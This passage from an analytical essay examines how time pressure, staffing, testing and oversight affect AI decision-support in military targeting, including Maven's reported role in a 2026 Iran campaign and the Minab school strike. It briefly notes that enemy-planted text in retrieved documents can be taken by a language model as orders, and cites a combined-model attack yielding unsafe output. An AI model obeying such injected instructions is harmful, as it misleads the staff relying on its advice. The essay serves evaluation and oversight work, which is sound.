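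The recommendations may not explain the whole gain. They appeared only at the end of the report, and in about a third of decisions (134 of 408) the participant had already moved on. Answers that participants settled on during the report were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was due to follow and 55% when none was, although the two displays showed the same kind of information up to then. Some of this gap arises because the first group excludes people who later corrected a wrong answer. Chance may account for some of the rest.

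The counts also give a rough idea of how doctors under a deadline treat advice that contradicts them. They corrected 15 (23%) of the 66 wrong answers they had already entered when a right recommendation appeared, and changed two (6%) of the 31 right answers they had already entered when a wrong one appeared. They mostly kept their first answers, missing 51 good corrections and accepting two bad ones. Because everyone had the same 30 seconds, the experiment can't show what the deadline changed.

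A study using a naval game has the same limitation. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), each player had five aircraft and two AI advisers. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier and the other recommended how many should attack the enemy's. The player had 30 seconds to decide while the battle continued. The analysis covers 26 video-game players, who each played six test games.

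The best results came from sending defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending a batch at once. After a bad game, players often left their defence mostly unchanged and delayed their attack, which mattered less. Parakh and Feigh suggest that because players learned the result only after a whole series of decisions, they couldn't tell which decision or adviser had caused it. A headquarters that uses one tool to find targets and another to plan strikes could make the same mistake after a failed mission. Since nobody played without advisers or with more time, the game can't show whether the advisers or the 30-second limit made this mistake more likely.

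The West Point aircraft task comes closer to varying time, with limits of seven or ten seconds. But Kahn and colleagues used both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden to set each round's difficulty, so the results don't show the effect of the three-second difference alone.

Combat differs from all these experiments in ways that could change the size of the effects, and perhaps their direction. Rosbach and colleagues point out that even in a hospital, time pressure usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown. In war, an enemy also tries to deceive the sensors, and a wrong decision can kill the people making it. The competition between thinking, reading and checking should carry over, because it depends only on having too little time. But specific figures, such as the rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54, are not a sound basis for predicting how a targeting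 cell will behave.

### USS Vincennes and the research that followed

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and climbed towards the ship. The Vincennes shot the airliner down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

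The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending, and one reported a military code. The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

It is therefore more accurate to say that the crew misread or misreported the system's data than to say, as Kahn and colleagues do, that they rejected its identification. Aegis did not advise the captain to hold fire, so we can learn little from the case about how he would have treated such advice. The case is strong evidence that people can misunderstand a situation even when the data on their screens are correct. The crew also faced a deadline, danger and a heavy workload at once, and we can't tell from a single event which mattered most.

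The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran through the 1990s. In one experiment, which Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty reported in 1999, naval teams learned to recognise signs of stress and change how they coordinated, for example by passing on information before a colleague asked for it. They performed significantly better in simulated combat than they had before the training, and better than a control group. The result supports training crews to work under stress, but the teams had no AI adviser, so it doesn't show whether the training would help them reject a machine's mistakes.

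### When hurried advice does harm

The joint-accuracy formula from the previous section shows what haste would have to do to make advice harmful. With the system that is right only 70% of the time, the analyst in that example scored 81%, compared with 75% alone. She followed 20% of the wrong advice that contradicted her and 60% of the right advice. If a deadline raises the first figure to 50% and nothing else changes, her accuracy is:

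0.75 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.50) + 0.25 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.7425

She is then right about 74% of the time, slightly less often than she would be alone. In 1,000 cases, the system leads her to miss about 113 answers she would have gotten right and corrects 105 she would have gotten wrong. She would break even if she followed about 47% of the wrong advice.

A deadline could easily change the other values too (all figures are invented).

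| Effect of the deadline | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 81% |
| She follows 50% of wrong advice | 75% | 74% |
| She follows 50% of wrong advice and 80% of right advice | 75% | 78% |
| She follows 50% of wrong advice, and her own first answers get worse | 65% | 70% |

In the last row the system helps, even though she does worse with it than she did alone with plenty of time. Testers must therefore compare people's performance with and without the system under the same deadline. The pathology results may show a similar pattern, since the countdown added 1.7 points to the specialists' error when they worked alone and only 0.5 when they used the AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

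### How many reviewers a day of targets needs

An evaluator can calculate how much time people have for review before running any experiment. Suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about the number that Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, says US forces struck on the first day of the war in Iran. If a proper review takes 20 minutes (an invented figure), the work takes:

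1,000 × 20 / 60 = 333 hours

Reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours takes 14 reviewers working without a break. If each can manage six hours of careful review a day, the headquarters needs 56. It needs twice as many if two people must examine every target, and still more if reviewers reject some targets and the commander still wants 1,000 approved.

An average also understates how many reviewers are needed in the busiest hours. If half the targets arrive within six hours, 28 people have to be reviewing at once to keep up. With only 14, a queue forms and somebody will be tempted to shorten the reviews.

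The number of reviewers also limits how long each review can last. Five reviewers working around the clock could spend an average of 7.2 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets in a day, so a force with five reviewers can't truthfully claim 20-minute reviews. Amoroso and colleagues repeat a press report in which an anonymous Israeli source described spending about 20 seconds on each target. At that rate, one person could review 1,000 targets in under six hours. Such reports are disputed, and staffing records could help show whether they are accurate.

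Staff don't always have to review every target in full on the day it is struck. A force may have vetted many of its opening targets months earlier, and those need only a quick check that nothing has changed. The evaluator should count them separately from targets that appeared during the day.

### Which remedies have evidence

The remedy researchers have studied most is having people record their own judgement before they see the advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared showing people an X-ray and the AI's findings together with asking them for their own diagnosis first. In a review of such experiments, Mastrianni and colleagues report that withholding the advice at first can make people accept less of it, whether it is right or wrong.

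Requiring analysts to answer before they see the AI's advice may not be worthwhile. In the worked example with the 74% result, halving the rates at which the analyst follows both wrong and right advice raises her accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With the more accurate system from the previous section, which is right 90% of the time, the same change lowers her accuracy from 87% to 81%. Under time pressure, answering first also made people slower without making them clearly more accurate. Testers should still ask for a first answer in trials, because without it they can't tell whether the advice corrected a person's answer or agreed with it. A force has less reason to require a first answer for every decision once the system is in service.

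Showing the system's uncertainty is attractive because a number takes only a second to read. Parakh and Feigh displayed a confidence score to half of their players but do not report whether it helped. Their score measured how far the software rated its chosen move above the alternatives, not the probability that the move was good. A badly trained system can rate a bad move far above the others. Before showing users such a score, testers should check that the system is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Users also need to know what to do with the score. One doctor in Mastrianni and colleagues' interviews said that a label of "medium risk" would leave him asking whether the system recommended the treatment.

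Explanations can help or mislead even when there is plenty of time, and the experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues review had mixed results on whether they reduce over-reliance. Under a deadline, reading an explanation also takes up some of the time available for the decision, so an explanation that helps when there are ten minutes to decide may do harm when there is only one minute.

Slowing down a decision does not automatically make people more sceptical of AI advice. Participants in the experiment by Cao and colleagues followed more advice when they had longer to consider it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), when little was at stake, people who took longer over a diagnosis had much better odds of correctly sticking to their own answer when the AI was wrong (odds ratio 3.09). With high stakes, this link almost disappeared (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1). Participants chose how long to take, and harder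 cases may have taken them longer, so these results do not show what an enforced pause would do. A pause is more likely to help if people have a specific check to do, such as calling a second sensor operator. It should apply only where the risk of a bad strike outweighs the risk of losing the target, for example when the target is close to homes and the analyst disagrees with the system.

Training operators with planted errors has a good rationale, but none of these experiments tested it directly. It would show operators that a usually reliable system can still be wrong, and give them practice at catching its mistakes. The paramedic results suggest teaching a short, fixed check, because rehearsed steps held up under stress when broader performance did not. On the Vincennes, such a check might have meant reading the altitude twice, several seconds apart, and saying aloud whether it was rising.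 The naval game suggests that instructors should also tell trainees promptly which adviser made each mistake, or they may learn the wrong lesson. The final test should include kinds of error that didn't appear in training. It should also measure how often trainees reject correct advice, since a course could appear to succeed by making them distrust everything.

### A trial with serving personnel

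To find out whether a deadline makes AI advice less useful, testers need to vary only the time limit. Serving analysts and targeting officers could judge vehicles like the truck in either ten minutes or three, with the right answers fixed in advance. Every case should appear equally often under both limits, so that the images aren't harder under the shorter one.

The system would be right 70% of the time for some participants and 90% for others, and all of them would first do enough practice cases to learn what to expect. In a master's thesis, van Rossum (2025) used a similar design with only 74 participants. The study crossed time pressure with advice that was 60% or 80% accurate, but the participants judged patterns that resembled QR codes.

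Testers also need to vary the stakes, because stakes change how people use their time. In *Raising the Stakes*, participants with more at stake took longer over their decisions when they had AI support, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.44). Testers cannot put lives at risk, but they can raise the stakes for half the participants by counting the results towards a qualification and having them defend their worst decisions before a senior officer. The other half would treat the session as practice.

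Two time limits, two levels of system accuracy and two levels of stakes make eight conditions with the system. People working alone add four more, one for each combination of time limit and stakes. The main measure is how much the system improves people's accuracy under each deadline. If they gain ten points from it when they have ten minutes and nothing when they have three, the shorter deadline has removed the benefit.

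Detecting whether a deadline changes the system's benefit requires a larger trial than detecting the benefit itself, because testers must compare two differences, each with its own random error. With average accuracy around 85%, detecting a ten-point change in the benefit requires about 400 independent decisions for each combination of time limit and working method (alone or with the system), twice the 199 per group needed to detect a ten-point benefit. Testing whether the deadline's effect depends on accuracy or stakes requires still more. Having each person work under both time limits, in random order, would reduce these numbers.

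Testers should ask a random half of the participants who use the system for an answer before they see its advice, because asking for a first answer may change how people treat the advice. Once testers know the effect of the deadline, they can repeat the trial with a long queue of cases, and then at the end of a night shift, changing one thing at a time.

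## Deciding to field a system and checking it in service

No trial can reproduce every enemy trick, sensor fault and hurried order that a system will meet in war. The people deciding whether to field it therefore have to act on incomplete evidence and correct the decision as more comes in.

### What use in war can show

War readily exposes faults. One mistaken strike on a hospital shows that a force with the system can still make that mistake, however well it did in trials. War also shows whether the software works despite bad communications and whether busy staff choose to use it.

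A good result in service is weak evidence that a system helped, because nobody fights the same campaign again without the software. The result may be due to better aircraft or a weaker enemy. The records needed to separate these causes are secret, and the officials who release figures usually want to keep the system. Those figures also tend to measure activity rather than benefit. Stanley told Congress that the 2026 campaign in Iran was validating Maven's approach "in real time", and cited a fourfold increase in users and an eightfold increase in daily AI data consumption. Both figures could be just as high if the advice were poor.

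### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States began its air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

Sources differ on what the often-repeated figure of about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours refers to. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000. Just Security writes that they reportedly selected more than 1,000, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. The Decoder reports that the language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000. These counts can differ, because a staff can reject a suggested target and a force may never strike one it has selected. Writers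 have probably used one number for all three.

Accounts of Claude's role differ too. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A point of interest may only be a place for an analyst to look at, while a suggested target is a proposal to attack. An evaluator would test those two functions differently, and the public record doesn't show which one Claude performed. Congress may not know either, since NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that senior members of the House committees that oversee defence could not say how the military was using AI against Iran.

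### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

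The best-supported finding is that the main targeting database still listed the school's site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The land had been part of a military compound, but satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Staff fed the database record into Maven with other potential targets, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Officials said that much of the work of preparing target lists, which used to take hours, took several minutes.

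The software's contribution beyond speed is harder to establish. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information, although it isn't clear why. That would be automation bias, in which personnel failed to check the information because the software didn't prompt them to. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a different account, reported by CNN. Three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts, and that personnel, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If this account is right, personnel overrode correct advice from the software.

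Both accounts could be true if they concern different people or different software, but they call for different remedies. Staff who expect a warning the software cannot give need either training in what it doesn't check or software that does check it. If staff dismissed warnings they had seen, another warning would do little, and the force would have to give them more time and restrict who may dismiss an alert.

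Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In March, sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says humans kept final authority over what to attack. Humans keep final authority with any decision-support system, so this doesn't show that the advice had no effect.

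The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described the inquiry as still unpublished and AI's role as unresolved.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded, without waiting for the Pentagon, that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another, at Lamerd, were war crimes. Its report is not binding. The legal duty to verify a target applies whatever software a force uses, so the finding doesn't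 show how much AI contributed.

Investigators could test that contribution by giving targeting teams the files as they stood on 27 February, with the Minab record mixed in among sound ones. Some teams would see Maven's recommendations and others would see the same data without them. Half of each group would work to the original deadline, and the other half would have more time. If the teams with more time caught the error and the others missed it, with or without Maven, haste would be the more likely cause. If seeing the recommendations made teams more likely to miss it, the software would be partly responsible, even though the false record came from elsewhere.

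### Gospel and Lavender

The evidence from Gaza is in greater dispute. Press reports describe Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people as possible militants, and Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures to attack. +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli military used AI to identify militants. The military has denied this. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that analysts must examine each target independently.

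The magazine says its military sources had direct knowledge, but outsiders can't question them. The military has the records, but it also has an interest in denying the story. Neither has published logs of what the system recommended, what people checked and whom the strikes killed.

Even the 10% false-positive rate that those sources gave for Lavender is ambiguous without a definition. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 2,000 of them militants, a 2,000-name list that was 10% wrong would include 200 civilians. If the system instead wrongly flagged 10% of all civilians, the list would include 9,800 civilians. Neither error rate would equal the share of strikes that hit civilians, because reviewers may remove names and a bomb aimed at a real militant may kill a family.

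### Losing the means to find errors

A force has to find its mistakes before it can learn from them. In August 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported in May that the department had not fully met any of the objectives on time.

By February 2025, much of the department's civilian-harm programme was going well. It had dedicated staff, new policies and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and the Army was building a platform to store civilian-harm reports in a standard form. That month, senior officials proposed cutting or ending the programme. The defence secretary announced no decision, but the Army stopped funding the platform, which had been on track for first use on 1 October 2025. Many of the staff left or moved to other jobs. The Army also stopped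 funding instructors who taught red teaming, in which independent staff challenge a plan or the identification of a target.

The review does not evaluate AI. Its fieldwork ended five months before the Iran campaign, so it can't show that the cuts caused the Minab strike. The Pentagon also disputes parts of it. The under secretary for policy replied that the centre still had full-time staff and complied with the law, and rejected the need for a compliance plan. But a former chief of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept (2026) that the review was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

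The Intercept reported in July that the centre had been cut from 40 people to nine. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site. They could not say whether a reviewer would have raised the alarm.

The lost data may do more lasting damage to evaluation. In May, the US commander overseeing the war said that his forces had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Suppose (with invented figures) that a force makes 20 mistaken strikes in a year and its investigators discover 15. The next year it adopts an AI system, cuts the investigators, makes another 20 mistaken strikes and discovers four. Recorded mistakes have fallen by 73%, and an official could sincerely credit the software, even though the force made as many mistakes as before.

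An investigator who discovers a mistaken strike still has to connect it to a record of what the system displayed beforehand to learn whether the advice caused it. A force that keeps good software logs but loses track of who died can't make that connection.

### What tests of AI agents can still support

Software agents make evidence harder to gather even when a force has plenty of staff. Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified eight underlying assumptions that agents weaken.

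| What testers assume | How an agent could break it |
|---|---|
| They can define the range of possible behaviour | It combines its tools into an action that nobody listed |
| They can specify the inputs | It chooses which sensors and reports to consult |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | It gains a new database or tool after approval |
| Repeated runs are independent and come from a stable process | An early choice changes every later step |
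| Evidence stays current until someone declares a change | It remembers earlier missions and behaves differently |
| The objective stays the same | It reorders priorities as the battle changes |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Two agents write sound plans that need the same aircraft |
| A person can supervise the system | It makes proposals faster than staff can check them |

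This analysis covers systems such as Agent Network, but not conventional vision models or language models that answer a single question and keep no memory. Richard and colleagues inferred most of the weaknesses from how agents work, without testing any in a headquarters, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. Still, the burden of proof is on anyone who makes a broad claim such as "Agent Network gives commanders sound options", and public test methods can't support that claim.

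Narrower claims are more promising. One is that an agent performs well within a defined mission, such as tracking vehicles on open roads with two named video feeds. Testers can sample that mission properly, although an enemy may push the agent outside it.

A claim can cover the agent's steps as well as its answer. An agent might correctly identify the truck by the farmhouse after consulting an image of a different truck. A tester would need to read the log to catch this mistake, because the answer alone would be marked as a success.

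Separate software can control some behaviour by enforcing rules before an action takes effect. For example, it could block any strike order that lacks a recorded human approval. These rules depend on accurate data, so a rule against striking listed schools would not have blocked the Minab strike, because the database listed the target as a military facility.

Testers can also measure how much results vary between runs by repeating the same scenario many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. Without this measurement, they can easily mistake random variation for progress. According to research cited by Richard and colleagues, the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

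Agents that have been tested individually still need to be tested together. In one experiment, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination to cause harm, so the figure doesn't predict what a military system would do, but it shows that two models can be much less safe together than apart.

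### When evidence expires

Test results describe one version of a system, with the data and memory it had at the time. A model update is the most obvious reason to test again. Suppose an old model is right in 900 of 1,000 test cases and its replacement in 920 (invented figures). The new model may have fixed 60 errors and introduced 40. Staff who had learned where the old model failed would keep checking for errors that had been fixed and could miss the new ones.

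Under its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon aims to put new commercial models into service within 30 days of public release. A trial with hundreds of serving personnel could easily take longer than that, and its results would then describe a model the force had already replaced. Testers need a large set of stored cases they can run on every new version in a day or two. They can then save trials with people for updates that change the advice substantially.

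A new data source can change the advice even if the model stays the same. It may bring in old records, as at Minab, or text that an enemy has planted. A language model can treat an instruction inside a retrieved document as an order from its user, and checking the document's format won't reveal this.

Accumulated memory is the hardest change to notice, because nobody has to install anything. Suppose an agent infers on Monday that a compound is military and saves that inference alongside its observations. On Thursday, a new shift inherits both and can't tell the inference from the observations. The software's version number hasn't changed, so normal procedures don't require a new test.

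Staff can keep a frozen copy of the approved system, with its original memory, and regularly give it the same live inputs as the fielded system. If their advice increasingly differs, memory has probably changed the fielded system's behaviour. People must then judge which advice is right, since the frozen copy may lack useful information. The system should also record the source and date of each item in its memory, so that staff can trace a false item and delete the conclusions the system drew from it.

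Repairs need testing as well. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Adding them was sensible, but the newspaper reported no figures for missed errors or false alarms. Staff may also stop checking old records themselves because the software now does it, so any error it misses would be more dangerous.

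### Approving a system in stages

A force should approve a system for a task and setting, with an end date. An invented approval might read as follows:

> Until 30 June, two named headquarters may use version 4.2 to rank weapons for use against vehicles in open country. They may not use it to propose targets or estimate civilian harm. Approval ends early if anyone changes the model, its data sources or its permissions.

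The system can first run on live data without showing its advice to anyone deciding on strikes. Testers can then compare its recommendations with what the staff did, at little risk, but they learn nothing about whether people would follow bad advice. Next, a few headquarters can use the system with extra reviewers. If the results are good and the force can train only a few more headquarters each month, it should draw lots to decide which ones go first, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison group, which evidence from war usually lacks.

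From the first day in service, the force needs to log each piece of advice, the decision, the time spent reviewing the evidence, and the outcome. Review time can be much shorter than the time a window was open. The advice entry should include the software version, the evidence on the screen and its age, any warning, and the name of anyone who dismissed the warning. People who haven't seen the advice should assess the outcomes. They should also assess a sample of rejected recommendations and of places where the system raised no alarm, because otherwise the force would learn only about the targets it struck.

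Testers can check whether people still catch errors by regularly planting recommendations they know to be wrong, such as one based on a ten-year-old record of a barracks that is now a clinic. It is safest to do this in a replay on a training copy of the system. If testers use the live system, an officer who knows about the planted recommendation must be able to stop it before any order reaches a weapon.

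The force should decide in advance which results will trigger a new test and which will end the approval. Suppose testers plant 20 wrong recommendations a month and investigate whenever staff catch fewer than 16. If the staff's true catch rate is 90%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 4% of months, and 41% of years will have at least one such month. If the rate has fallen to 70%, there is a 76% chance of an investigation in the first month. A poor month should therefore lead to a larger test before anyone withdraws the system. But a single recommendation to strike a correctly listed hospital is serious enough to suspend that function at once.

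Some questions will still be open when a system is approved, such as how it performs when the enemy jams two sensors at once. Richard and colleagues recommend assigning an owner to such uncertainty and setting conditions under which the evidence expires. The owner should be a named person who has the power to suspend the system and a deadline for answering the question. Minab shows what can happen without such an owner. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of Maven's data, while some of the staff using Maven expected the software to find stale records.

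### Why a 98% acceptance rate proves little

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. Their warning is an expert judgment, not a measurement, but it points to a gap in approval logs, which don't show whether humans controlled the decisions. In an invented example, three headquarters each receive 1,000 recommendations and accept 980.

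| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters A rejects exactly the wrong ones | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Headquarters B rejects 20 at random | 20 | about 0 | about 20 |
| Headquarters C has a worse system and rejects only wrong ones | 200 | 20 | 180 |

A, B and C all have an acceptance rate of 98%, but oversight works perfectly at A and hardly at all at B. At C, the reviewers reject no good advice but miss 90% of the errors. A rising rate is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the system has improved or that approval has become routine.

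Testers can use planted cases to distinguish these headquarters. If staff catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. Testers also need to know how often the same staff reject sound advice.

### What current rules require

American rules are stricter for weapons than for software that gives advice. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of the weapons it covers and further testing after changes, but it excludes software that only recommends targets. The January 2026 strategy does apply to decision support, but it mainly calls for speed and allows officials to waive internal requirements that no statute imposes. The Pentagon's 2024 test manual does not fill this gap for language models either.

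The strongest US duty to check results comes from laws on civilian harm, which apply whether or not software contributed to a strike. They require the Department of Defense to have a civilian-casualty policy with uniform procedures for recording and investigating harm, and to run the civilian-protection centre. The department's Inspector General warned that the department may not be complying with its own policy, and therefore with the law that requires it.

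Britain's JSP 936 covers military AI in general, including software that only advises. It sets testing rules and makes senior officers responsible for AI in their part of defence. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it can serve as a checklist for evaluating decision support. But it is policy, so the Ministry of Defence can change it without a vote in Parliament.

International commitments are broader and weaker. NATO's principles for responsible AI call for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, explicitly includes decision support and asks states to monitor systems that keep learning. Neither is legally binding or sets a limit on errors. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions does require member states to review new weapons, but it may not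 cover advisory software.

Some American lawmakers want firmer rules. Senator Mark Kelly has pointed out that Congress has set no clear statutory framework for AI in lethal operations. One expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Pentagon directives are a poor substitute because the executive can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise them. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). At Minab, the non-AI source could have been the same outdated database, which would have confirmed the mistake. A better rule would require a recent source that does not depend on the record under review.
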